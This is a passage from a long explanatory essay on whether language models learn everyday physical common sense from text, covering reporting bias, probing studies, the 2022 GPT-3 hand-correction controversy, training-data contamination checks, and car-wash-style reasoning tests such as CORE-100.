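Writers tend to leave out the obvious, a habit researchers call reporting bias. As a result, how often something appears in text is a poor guide to how often it happens. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example of plane crashes, which get far more coverage than motorcycle crashes. Michael suggests comparing how often people write "pigs fly" and "pigs walk".

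Reporting bias can teach a model something false as well as leave gaps in what it learns. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* that "green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. When they gave an older model, RoBERTa, a sentence to complete about the colour of most bananas, its top choice was green.

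*The World of an Octopus* (2021) collected people's judgments of the colours of 521 common objects and concluded that reporting bias made text-only models "inherently limited". Liu and colleagues then tested much larger text-only models on the same objects, with eleven colours to choose from. The table shows how often each method picked the colour that people considered most typical.

| Method | All 521 objects | 198 objects with one typical colour |
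|---|---|---|
| Counting phrases in Google's books | 36.3% | 43.9% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 36.1% | 40.4% |
| Largest GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 63.1% | 82.3% |
| Largest PaLM (a Google model), 540 billion parameters | 64.9% | 80.8% |

The larger models saw five worked examples first. GPT-2 had a different advantage, because the earlier researchers tried ten wordings and kept its best result for each object.

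The large models improved most on objects with one typical colour, which are the objects whose colour people have least reason to mention. Larger versions of PaLM also agreed more closely with people's judgments and slightly less with the phrase counts. They were therefore doing more than repeating the most common phrase, so "inherently limited" was too strong, at least for colour.

The models in the colour study may have read the objects' colours rather than inferred them. The phrase counts included only a colour word followed by the object, so they would have missed "bananas turn yellow as they ripen". They also came from Google's books, not the models' training data. Models may likewise have read that objects move with the table under them, which is LeCun's example. Searching a published training corpus for that fact, in any wording, would help to show whether a model could have read it.

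### Trays, trains and bumped tables

Writers who leave out a physical fact still write about its consequences. Suppose a reader has never seen a moving surface and is considering three rules for what happens to an object on one. This table lists four invented sentences, none of which describes somebody pushing a table to move it, and shows which rules each sentence fits.

| Sentence | The object stays where it is in the room | The object always sticks to the surface | The object moves with the surface unless the movement is sudden |
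|---|---|---|---|
| She carried four full glasses across the lawn on a tray. | No | Yes | Yes |
| His tea was still on the table when the train reached York. | No | Yes | Yes |
| A dog ran into the table and a cup slid off the edge. | Yes | No | Yes |
| The train braked hard and the cups shot off the tables. | No | No | Yes |

If objects stayed where they were in the room, nobody could carry drinks on a tray. If they always stuck to the surface, a dog couldn't knock a cup off a table by bumping the table. Only the correct rule fits all four sentences, and it also gives the right answer for an ordinary push.

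To put a number on this, suppose that the reader starts with no preference among the rules, and that each sentence is ten times as likely to appear if a rule fits it as if it doesn't. After four sentences, the rule that objects stay where they are has a thousandth of the weight of the correct rule, and the rule that they always stick has a hundredth. The correct rule's probability is then

1 / (1 + 0.01 + 0.001) ≈ 99%

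If each sentence were only three times as likely, the figure would still be 87%. A training corpus contains a huge number of sentences about trays, trains and cups.

A model can also learn from what text leaves out. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that impossible events are almost absent from training text, so models correctly treat them as very improbable. No ordinary story has a waiter walk off with a tray while the glasses hang in the air. Telling likely events from unlikely ones is harder, because writers mention unlikely events disproportionately often. A model might therefore learn that a mug moves with its table but overestimate how often it spills, because writers rarely mention the times it doesn't.

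The example depends on the model treating a tray, a train table and a kitchen table as the same kind of thing. A model could instead predict text fairly well by learning separately which words tend to follow "tray", "train" and "table". In that case, the sentences about trains wouldn't help it with a pushed table. Millions of training repetitions might not fix this, because the separate word patterns might already predict the text well enough.

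### General laws or separate habits?

To test what a model learns, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used planetary motion, where the correct law is known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they simulated many solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions were accurate, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

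They then trained it a little further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A model that had already learned something like Newton's law should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. The formula that best fitted its predictions was nonsense, and it changed from one set of solar systems to another. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model had learned a patchwork of rules that worked for particular tasks.

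Models trained on the board game Othello had a similar weakness. Their behaviour tracked the set of legal next moves more closely than the positions of the pieces. That set is enough to predict a legal move, but different positions can share the same set.

These results show that a model can predict accurately without learning a general law. They also pose a problem for LeCun's argument, because the planet model didn't learn the law even from exact records of motion, which are the kind of information he says text lacks.

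*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigated what had gone wrong. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own label. At the start of training, the labels for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones, so the model had to learn which positions were close together, and it only partly succeeded.

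The Stanford group measured this with a linear probe. A model represents each label as a list of numbers, and the probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, fitted to reproduce a known quantity, here a planet's position. The best sum accounted for about 86% of the variation in position, but it blurred a circular orbit into four clouds of points. The force of gravity depends on distance, and a model with such a poor map can't work out distances reliably.

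The researchers gave the model coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of labels, and added random errors to its training inputs so that small mistakes in its predictions didn't build up. They also limited how many earlier positions it could use. The model fitted an ellipse and continued the curve when it had a long record of the orbit, but developed an internal representation of Newton's forces when it had only the most recent positions.

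A standard approximation shows why recent positions are enough. Over a short time Δt, a planet's next position is

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + **a** Δt²

where **a** is its acceleration due to gravity. The last two positions give everything except **a**, so a model that can't see the rest of the orbit has to work out the effect of gravity.

The planet model therefore failed because of how it was built and trained, and prediction can lead to a general law under the right conditions. Language models also start with unrelated labels, since they have no built-in information that "tray" and "table" are alike. More data can help. In a simpler experiment with waves, doubling the training data cut the variation the probe couldn't explain by about 55%, though the gains slowed in much larger runs. Another advantage of a language model over a planet model is that its training text can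 include Newton's law.

Chalmers cites studies of language models' internals by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues, which suggest that models trained on text arrange colours and spatial directions in nearly the same pattern as models that also learn from images. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, a 2025 philosophy paper, notes that some authors use such correspondences to answer the octopus argument. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) counts such similarities as evidence that meaning doesn't require sensory experience.

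They are good evidence that text contains the pattern, but it is harder to establish whether a model uses the pattern when it answers a question. Vafa and colleagues point out that a probe can find several descriptions of the same situation inside a model without showing which one the model relies on.

### Separating text from images

Models that also learned from images can't test a claim about text alone, so it matters how much the images contribute. Chalmers reports that OpenAI gave exams, such as those for law school, to a text-only version of GPT-4 and a version that accepted images, and that their scores were usually equal or very close. This suggests that images added little to what the exams measured. But law exams have few questions about everyday physics, and images might matter most for facts that people rarely write down.

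Tests of text-only models are more direct evidence. Early ones include PIQA (2020), a test of physical common sense that Choi helped to write, and PROST (Physical Reasoning about Objects Through Space and Time). But in a written test, a model may choose a correct sentence just because it is more familiar.

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, designed their questions so that knowing which sentence is more common doesn't help. In one, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns either left or right. The model has to match each turn with the correct result, that the piano is now to Ali's right or to his left. Each result is correct after one turn and wrong after the other. Another question asks whether an object that somebody drops or lifts is moving towards the ground or away from it.

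They tested 20 language models with between 1.3 and 70 billion parameters on 4,374 such items, covering social as well as physical knowledge. Guessing would score 50%. The best model, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored 80%, and people scored 95%. On spatial relations the models averaged only 62%, and the best of them reached 75%, against 96% for people. People made mistakes too, often accepting that a bakery north of somebody would be south of them after they turned round.

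The best score is well above chance, so these models had learned a good deal about everyday physics from text, although the test doesn't show how much of it anyone had stated outright. The models still scored below people, but the rest may also be learnable from text, since these models are old and newer ones could score higher.

One small model, phi-1.5, did better than people on the 75 items about physical dynamics, such as telling rolling from sliding. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that this might be due to its unusual training, which relied heavily on text generated by other language models. Perhaps such text spells out things that people leave unsaid. If so, human writing does omit some everyday physics, as the critics said, but they were wrong to think a model couldn't learn it from text. The evidence is thin, and phi-1.5's successor, phi-2, did worse than a version of GPT-2 on spatial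 relations.

Some of the models in the EWoK study had been through post-training, so they had learned from more than raw text. But most had been through only the main stage of training, and extra training on instructions didn't consistently raise or lower scores. Post-training therefore probably wasn't the main source of the knowledge the study measured.

A stricter test would be to train two otherwise identical models on the same searchable text, give images to only one, and ask both about everyday physics. If the images helped mainly with facts missing from the text, Browning and LeCun would have good evidence that language leaves out something models need. A text-only model that got those facts right would be the clearest evidence against LeCun's reason, because it couldn't have read the answers.

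## Were the solved examples fixed one by one?

When a model solves an example that its predecessor got wrong, it may have learned more about the world, or its developers may have taught it that one answer. In March 2022, Gary Smith thought he had caught OpenAI teaching a model specific answers. He later said he had been mistaken, but narrower forms of his suspicion are harder to dismiss.

### Gary Smith's accusation

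Smith had read that about 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT. He concluded in Mind Matters that they were cleaning up GPT-3's answers by hand, and on 18 March he retried the questions it had got wrong in January. He asked twice whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. Both times GPT-3 advised against it, in identical words. Only one of its four January answers had been no. He also asked why Donald Trump's use of the word "great" on Twitter was correlated with the temperature in Pyongyang three days later. GPT-3 had given eight silly answers in January, but now it replied every time that there was no known reason.

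Smith then made up new questions. GPT-3 answered that a box is easier to catch than an angry cat because boxes are much larger. He predicted to one of his sons that the contractors would soon fix this answer, and the next day GPT-3 answered that a box is easier to catch because it is stationary. Six other answers improved overnight. On 18 March, for example, GPT-3 gave "no definitive answer" when asked whether he should start a campfire with a match or a bat, and on 19 March it recommended the match. When he asked about a box or a match instead, the answer was still noncommittal. Smith took this to confirm that somebody had corrected only the questions he had already asked.

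Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, repeated the story on his widely read blog, under a headline about an army of humans fixing GPT-3's bad answers. Katyanna Quach, a reporter for The Register, asked OpenAI about it, and a spokesperson told her that the company "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Smith then wrote on Gelman's blog that he had been mistaken, and Gelman changed the headline and added a correction. The suspicion had already spread, and in April another contributor to Mind Matters (2022) described running experiments to test whether people were secretly supplying some of GPT-3's answers.

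A denial from the company under suspicion is weak evidence against Smith's theory. GPT-3's answers are better evidence against it.

### What chance and a new model can explain

In January, GPT-3 answered the stairs question correctly in one of four tries. If that was its true rate, it would get the next two right about 6% of the time without any change to the model. The true rate could also have been higher, because four answers are too few to estimate it precisely. A model that was right 40% of the time could easily have got only one of the four right, and it would get the next two right 16% of the time.

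But chance doesn't explain everything Smith saw. A model whose answers varied so much in January was unlikely to give the same two-sentence reply twice. The answers to the Pyongyang question are even harder to attribute to chance. Suppose Smith repeated it only twice in March, so that two of the ten answers were sensible. If nothing had changed, the chance that those two would come last is 1 in 45. Either the model or its settings must have changed.

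OpenAI had just released a new model. OpenAI's *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities* announced "new versions" of GPT-3, including text-davinci-002, and *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3* dates the release to 15 March, three days before Smith's retest. One of Gelman's readers ran Smith's prompts on both the old and new versions. The answers Smith got on 18 March matched those of the older text-davinci-001, which were more hedged, and the answers he got on 19 March matched those of text-davinci-002.

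Smith's article doesn't record which version he used or at what temperature, so nobody can confirm this. But two models at a temperature near zero would produce the pattern he reported, in which repeating a question gave the same answer all day on 18 March and a different answer all day on 19 March. A change of model would also explain why seven answers to one user's questions improved on the same night without anyone having to correct them individually.

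If the reader was right, nobody could have written the new answers in response to Smith, because OpenAI had released the model before he asked about the cat. The only exception would be if OpenAI had updated the model after he asked, which it reserved the right to do without changing the model's name.

The contractors did contribute to the improvement. OpenAI said it had trained both versions on answers written by people and on answers from its models that raters had scored 7 out of 7. This taught the models how to answer questions in general, including ones the contractors had never seen.

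Other readers asked the campfire question again and got varied answers, whereas a stored correction would have been the same each time. One reader got four answers: three recommended the match and the fourth allowed either. Another posted seven answers about matches and bats, including advice to use a bat in the backcountry, which no contractor would have written. OpenAI's website could also display the probability of each word as the model produced it. If people had been writing the answers, the company would have had to fake those probabilities.

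Smith's retest of the dining table example also suggests that the examples weren't fixed one by one. Asked how to get the table into the living room, GPT-3 now wrote that you would have to "serve the dinner in the dining room". Smith called this sensible. It is sensible advice to a host, but it doesn't complete the sentence, which is about moving the table, so someone paid to correct the example would be unlikely to have written it.

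One of the supposed corrections did not last. On 18 March GPT-3 gave a hedged answer when asked whether Smith should use random numbers to grade his students, and on 19 March its answer was no. By 28 March the answer was hedged again and included a suggestion that he consider whether random numbers would be fair to everyone. Smith thought this last answer was more sophisticated.

He had a good idea for a test, which was to change the question slightly and see whether the improvement survived. But he reported only one altered question, and it was a poor one because matches come in boxes and a cardboard box burns well. In June 2022, GPT-3 still generated the answer that studying after a test "couldn't hurt". In Mind Matters' *The LLM Deep Fake* (2023), he called language models "far more impressive" than they had been.

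### How a published example can reach a model

A famous example can affect a later model even if nobody rewrites answers by hand. This can happen in at least five ways.

| Route | What enters the training data | How to classify it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied text | The question with the old model's wrong answer | Contamination, though it may favour the wrong answer |
| Copied text with a solution | The question with the right answer | Contamination, and mere recall if the model can answer only that question |
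| Human-written demonstrations | A contractor's answer | Targeted patching if the contractor works from a list of published failures and only those improve, otherwise ordinary learning |
| User feedback | A user's rating or correction of an answer | Ordinary learning if developers collect it on all sorts of questions, targeted patching if they pick out the famous ones and only those improve |
| Synthetic problems | Many generated questions of the same type, with different objects and numbers | Learning, because similar questions improve too, but possibly of a narrow kind |

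Copied text is often of limited help to a model. If an article mocks GPT-3 for sawing a door in half, the next model trains on the prompt followed by that answer. The model could still learn from the mockery that the answer is wrong, but not just by repeating the usual next words. Marcus and Davis's article was more useful than most because it also gave natural solutions.

While developing GPT-4, OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue and used them in post-training. If enough people typed in a famous trick question and flagged the reply, the example could reach the training data without anyone at OpenAI reading the article it came from or deliberately trying to fix it.

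Synthetic problems are the hardest to classify. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, describes models trained on maths problems copied from a test with only the numbers changed. A developer could likewise generate thousands of variants of Choi's laundry question, with towels and socks on a washing line. A model trained on these should handle any number of garments, so the training would do more than fix a single example. The model might still answer that thirty potatoes take longer to bake than five in a large oven, which is wrong for the same reason.

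### Which examples came after the cutoff?

An example published after a model's training data was collected can't have been in that data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the vast majority of GPT-4's main training data ends in September 2021. The table compares that date with the publication dates of the famous physical examples.

| Example | First published | Distance from cutoff | GPT-4's published answers |
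|---|---|---|---|
| Broken water bottle, anvil | January 2020 | 20 months before | Right |
| Dining table, cigarette in lemonade | August 2020 | 13 months before | Right |
| Object on a pushed table | January 2022 | 4 months after | None |
| Nine eggs and a laptop | March 2023 | 18 months after | Workable, from an early version |
| Drying clothes | April 2023 | 19 months after | Wrong, then right by June |
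| Jugs, bridge over nails | April 2023 | 19 months after | Wrong |
| Seven gears | 2023 | At least 15 months after | Mixed |

All four examples that GPT-4 got right in the LessWrong retest are old enough to have been in its main training data, so the date test can't rule out contamination. The test does rule it out for LeCun's table, at least for the bulk of the data, but nobody has published GPT-4's answer to that example. The egg puzzle is the best evidence for the model, because the Microsoft team published the puzzle and GPT-4's answer together.

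The cutoff also has exceptions. OpenAI says in a footnote to its report that both the main training data and the post-training data "contain a small amount of more recent data", but doesn't say what this includes. Even a small share of such a huge collection could be a great many pages, so the transcript of LeCun's interview could be among them.

Different versions of GPT-4 can also have different training cutoffs. *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) tested gpt-4-0613, with training data up to September 2021, and gpt-4-0125-preview, with data up to December 2023. By the later date, LeCun's interview, the egg problem and Choi's talk were all public. A report that "GPT-4" solved one of these examples is therefore hard to interpret without the exact version. According to the study, publishing a question also doesn't necessarily reveal its answer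 to a model. The Polish exams went online in zipped files, with the answers in separate documents that listed only question numbers and letters. Critics of language models usually printed the question and an explanation of the mistake on the same page, which is much easier for a model to learn from.

The dates suggest that GPT-3 didn't learn some of its correct answers from the published examples. According to an OpenAI help page, the training data ends in June 2021 for text-davinci-002 and in October 2019 for several smaller GPT-3 models. Smith published his stairs question in January 2022, so text-davinci-002 can't have picked up the answer from his article during its main training. If the original GPT-3 had the same October 2019 limit as the smaller models, its successes with the anvil and the bear in 2020 can't have come from training on published answers either.

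But a publication date after the model's training cutoff shows only that the particular example wasn't in the training data. The data may still have included an older explanation of the same fact, such as a physics exercise about a crate on a truck.

The drying-clothes example looks most like a targeted patch, because each time the model got one of Choi's old questions right, it failed a new variation. That pattern fits a patch but doesn't show that anyone intended one. The model version labelled 0613, for 13 June, is dated five days before her first retest and still had the September 2021 cutoff. If Choi was using that version, the improvement can't have come from pretraining on her talk, unless the talk was in the small amount of later data. It could have come from post-training (through contractors, flagged answers or general improvement) or from luck.

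### What contamination checks can find

Developers can search their training data for test questions. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character stretches from each question, and looked for any of them in the main training data. This would normally catch a copy of Marcus and Davis's dining-table prompt, but it would miss a differently worded page about getting a wide table through a narrow door, even if the page gave the answer.

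OpenAI applied the check to exams and standard benchmarks, and its report mentions no search for the critics' examples. It also didn't explicitly check the post-training data. This probably made little difference for the exams, because GPT-4 scored about as well on multiple-choice questions before post-training as after it. Post-training mattered more on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions with tempting wrong answers, such as whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. GPT-4 was only slightly better at it than GPT-3.5 before post-training, and much better afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not checked the human-feedback data for TruthfulQA questions. The critics' trick questions are more like TruthfulQA than a law exam, so a patch would be most likely to make a difference if it were in the unchecked data.

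Searching for matching text misses most reworded copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for questions that matched a test item in substance but not in wording. They covered all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the main training data. They found at least one such match for every task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. When they applied GPT-4's 50-character check to the matching pairs, it removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.27% of the MBPP pairs.

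They then trained Olmo 3 further on copies of half the MBPP tasks and tested it on both halves.

| Extra training | Gain on the copied half | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 17 points | 2 points |
| Reworded copies | 9 points | 7 points |

Exact copies helped the model with the questions it had been given but hardly at all with the rest, so they worked roughly like a patch for each question. Reworded copies taught it something about the type of question and also raised its score on a different set of programming tasks from 55% to 67%.

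The distinction doesn't always hold. On a test of reasoning about long stories, exact and reworded copies both raised scores by about 20 points on both halves. The model got no better at a separate set of detective puzzles, but this is weak evidence because its scores on those were close to guessing anyway. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for improvement on new questions from the same test but not on related tests. None of this involved everyday physics, but it suggests a possibility between fixing examples one by one and general learning, in which a model could get better at every puzzle about drying laundry without getting better at anything else.

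A model also doesn't necessarily remember everything it has read. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small models on text to which they had added exact copies of questions from seven benchmarks, including PIQA, the test of physical common sense. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 52% on questions it had never seen, 68% on those it had seen four times and 95% on those seen 144 times. For a model half that size, they estimated that a single copy could add as much as 3 points.

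Later training can erase these gains. Bordt and colleagues found that a smaller model lost all the benefit of even 144 copies after enough further training on clean text. In an existing model with 7 billion parameters, four copies raised scores by 17 points, but 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. So one copy of LeCun's interview somewhere in GPT-4's training data might have had little effect. Marcus's examples differ because bloggers kept reprinting them. Larger models also memorise more from the same text, and GPT-4 is presumably far larger than any of these. Post-training comes near the end, so there is little later training to erase a correction made then.

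Developers now search their training data more thoroughly for test material. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for post-training, looks for eight-word phrases that the training data shares with the tests. For maths and knowledge tests, it also searches for passages with similar meaning, and people check the closest matches. One of these searches falsely flagged 11,874 training samples that shared only routine code with a single test task. But the recipe screens only for the benchmarks whose scores it reports. A developer could follow it exactly and still train on every example in this history, because nobody has made them into a benchmark.

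Outsiders who can't see the training data have to look for signs of memorisation in the model's answers, and post-training can hide those signs. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) started with a model contaminated with test questions and trained it further with automatic rewards. A detection method based on how much a model's answers vary scored 57% after 64 training steps and 53% after 156, where 50% is chance. A method that compares the model with a reference model still scored 88% after 64 steps, but outsiders don't always have a suitable reference model.

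### Secret training data

In June 2022 Marcus complained that because companies kept their training sets "under lock and key", outsiders could not tell whether they had added his examples. He had another reason to distrust OpenAI. When he and Davis asked for access to GPT-3 in 2020, the company's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, promised them special priority but, by Marcus's account, never followed up.

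The complaint about secrecy is fair. OpenAI, citing competition and safety, gave no details in its GPT-4 report of how it put together the training data. Test material also gets into training data by accident. While checking GPT-4, OpenAI discovered that the training data included parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, and it left BIG-bench out of its results. Olmo 3's developers had unknowingly trained the model on about half of a logic test whose scores they reported. They fixed the error after outsiders found it in the public training data, a check that nobody outside OpenAI could have made on GPT-4.

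Still, secrecy shows only that OpenAI could have patched the examples, and the results from 2022 make a systematic effort unlikely. Marcus and Davis's log had been online for almost two years when they reran 80 of its prompts on text-davinci-002. OpenAI could have used the full list to correct their examples one by one, yet the model failed 32 of the 80. It also still failed the older and better-known example of the broken water bottle. Marcus himself attributed the improvements mainly to larger amounts of text.

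There is less evidence for GPT-4, because nobody reran the log. OpenAI could settle much of the question by searching its training data, including the post-training data, for a few dozen famous prompts and publishing what it found. It could also try those prompts on GPT-4 as it was before post-training. If that version solved them, contractors and user feedback couldn't be the main reason for GPT-4's right answers. Until then, outsiders can change the questions slightly and check whether the model still answers correctly, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes for models with undisclosed training data.

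## Do models that pass the examples also handle altered and new ones?

There is an old riddle about which weighs more, a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of steel. They weigh the same. With two kilograms of feathers and one kilogram of steel, the feathers obviously weigh more, but anyone who has only learned to reply "they weigh the same" will get it wrong. Replacing the steel with lead should not change either answer.

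A good test of whether a model understands a riddle should include some versions that change a relevant fact and others that change an irrelevant one. A model that understands the situation will change its answer only when the relevant fact changes. One that has memorised the riddle will keep its answer in both cases, and one that has only learned to expect trick questions may change it in both.

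Altered versions can also dispel the suspicion that developers trained a model on one famous example. Programmers like to compare models by asking each for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. Willison (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models drew 48 combinations of animals and vehicles, three times each. The pelicans on bicycles looked no better than the other drawings.

### The car wash question

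In February 2026 a new question about everyday physics spread across social media. Somebody wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

IBM describes two common reactions. Sceptics took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all, while others blamed the testers for an unclear question. The question is slightly unclear, since it doesn't say where the car is. But the reason given in the answers that recommended walking was that it saves fuel over such a short distance, not that the car was already at the car wash. Walking to save fuel is sensible advice for almost any other errand.

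In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Felix Wunderlich put the question to 53 models, which had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Wunderlich works at Opper, a company that gives customers access to many models through one service. On the first try, 11 models chose "drive". He then asked each model ten more times.

| Right answers out of ten | Models |
|---|---|
| 10 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite) |
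| 8 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 models, including Kimi K2.5 (5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (4) |
| 0 | 33 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 |

Newer models didn't always do better. GPT-5 was right seven times, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. Davis had warned about this kind of backsliding in 2022. Even a perfect score of ten out of ten shows, with 95% confidence, only that a model is right at least 74% of the time.

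Some right answers rested on reasons that had little to do with the car. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on the first try, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. It made the same argument in the ten later runs but concluded each time that the user should walk. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car would still be at home.

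Many people said that humans would fail too, so Wunderlich had the survey company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people. Only 71.5% chose "drive". He concluded that GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, was about as reliable as the average person, but the two figures measure different things. GPT-5 gave different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Each person answered only once, so most of them might say "drive" every time, and the rest may have misread the question or pressed a button at random. Wunderlich points out that they had no time to think.

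Later models still gave different answers to the question after it became famous. In Opper's undated comparison, *I want to wash my car*, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 recommended driving, while GPT-5.5 recommended walking to save fuel. The comparison has only one answer from each model, so it doesn't show how often any of them gets the question right.

### Buying a gift card at the car wash

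A model might answer "drive" because it has worked out that the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to recommend driving. Li and colleagues distinguish between these explanations by also asking about going to the same car wash to buy a gift card. The answer will change to "walk" if the model has worked out why the car matters, but will still be "drive" if it just favours driving.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of this kind, called CORE-100. The two versions of a scenario differ by a few words at most. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. Five people rated each version, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four agreed on the better action. Ten models then answered every version seven times.

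Let p_A be how often a model chooses the more demanding action, such as driving, when the hidden requirement applies, and p_R how often it chooses that action when the requirement is gone. The researchers call the difference selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R

A model that always outputs "drive" scores 100% on the original questions but has a selectivity of 0, compared with 1 for a perfect model. The table shows five of the ten models, with selectivity calculated before rounding.

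| | Requirement applies (p_A) | Requirement removed (p_R) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The stronger models clearly responded to the fact that mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the demanding action 82 percentage points more often when it was necessary, which it couldn't have done by reciting one answer to both versions. But it also behaved as if a requirement applied in 18% of the cases where none did, and a test with only questions like the original would have missed this. The human score is slightly inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios stayed in the test.

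Selectivity counts both kinds of mistake equally, although one is worse for the user. Somebody who drives 50 metres to a car wash to buy a gift card wastes some petrol, but somebody who walks there to get the car washed has to go home and fetch it. The five strongest models missed a real requirement at most 4% of the time, so most of their mistakes were the less serious kind, in which they assumed a requirement that didn't exist.

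The big exception was scenarios in which an object has to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. When the requirement applied, the ten models together answered correctly 73% of the time in these scenarios, compared with 92% to 100% for the other types. GPT-5.4 scored only 47% in the object scenarios. When asked about having new tyres put on a car at a shop across the street, the models recommended driving in an average of 46% of their answers.

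These results date from July 2026, five months after the car wash question went viral. Any fix developers had made for that question didn't carry over to the tyre shop question. The results fit LeCun's forecast, in his conversation with Manyika, that a model would do well on familiar questions and then turn out to lack some very basic notion. They also support Marcus's expectation that failures in physical reasoning would remain easy to find. But none of the ten models came from OpenAI's GPT-6 series or Anthropic's Claude Fable series, so the weakness may be smaller in the best current models.

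### How far away does the car wash have to be?

Li and colleagues also measured how distance affected the answers of seven models whose parameters are public. With such models, researchers can read the probability of each answer directly instead of sampling many times. They calculated the score

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

which is positive when a model prefers walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

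If a model had fully taken in that the car must be there, its score for the car wash would stay negative at every distance. Instead, the car wash scores rose and fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee shop scores:

s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) + δ

Here δ is a roughly constant negative number, between −2.0 and −10.1 depending on the model. The need for the car pushed every model towards driving, but in six of the seven, a short distance pushed more strongly towards walking. Those six recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

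The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, correctly preferred driving at every distance. But even for coffee 10 metres away, its score was only 0.9, which makes "walk" about 2.5 times as likely as "drive" (e^0.9 ≈ 2.5). A shift of −2.5 lowers the score to about −1.6, which makes "drive" about five times as likely as "walk". The model was right because its preference for walking was so weak that the need for the car could easily outweigh it.

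This experiment describes snap judgements, because the researchers read off the probabilities immediately after the question, before the model could write out any reasoning. The format matters a lot, since GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six wordings of the question in this experiment but chose it only once in ten tries in Wunderlich's test.

### Knowing that the car has to be there

A model that recommends walking to the car wash may still have the knowledge that the car must be there to be washed. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested this by changing the instructions that came with the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong in all 20 tries when it received the question alone. When Jo told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering, it was right in 85% of tries. When Jo gave it details about the user's car and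 where it was parked, it was right in only 30%.

Unlike the extra details, the instruction gave Sonnet 4.5 no new facts. It only made the model state what the user was trying to achieve. That was usually enough, so the model must already have had the knowledge it needed.

The benefit largely disappeared when the instruction was part of a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 tries when it received only this instruction and the question. When the same instruction was inside each of two longer sets of instructions, of the sort companies write for their products, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 tries with one set and 6 of 20 with the other.

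Both experiments used only the version in which driving is the right answer, so an instruction that made the model recommend driving for every errand would have looked just as successful. Li and colleagues tested three similar instructions on four models, using their pairs. Only one of the twelve combinations of instruction and model reliably improved selectivity, and only slightly. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions made it no better at identifying real requirements and about 5 percentage points more likely to act on absent ones. Sonnet 4.6's perfect score is less likely to come from a general push towards driving, though, because all 100 of those answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash.

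In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) looked in a wider range of situations for the same gap between knowing something and using that knowledge. Their test, SaliTrap, has 1,145 questions about tasks that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or using a lighter 50 metres under water. The questions include plenty of numbers to encourage a calculation, but a model should point out the problem instead of producing a plan.

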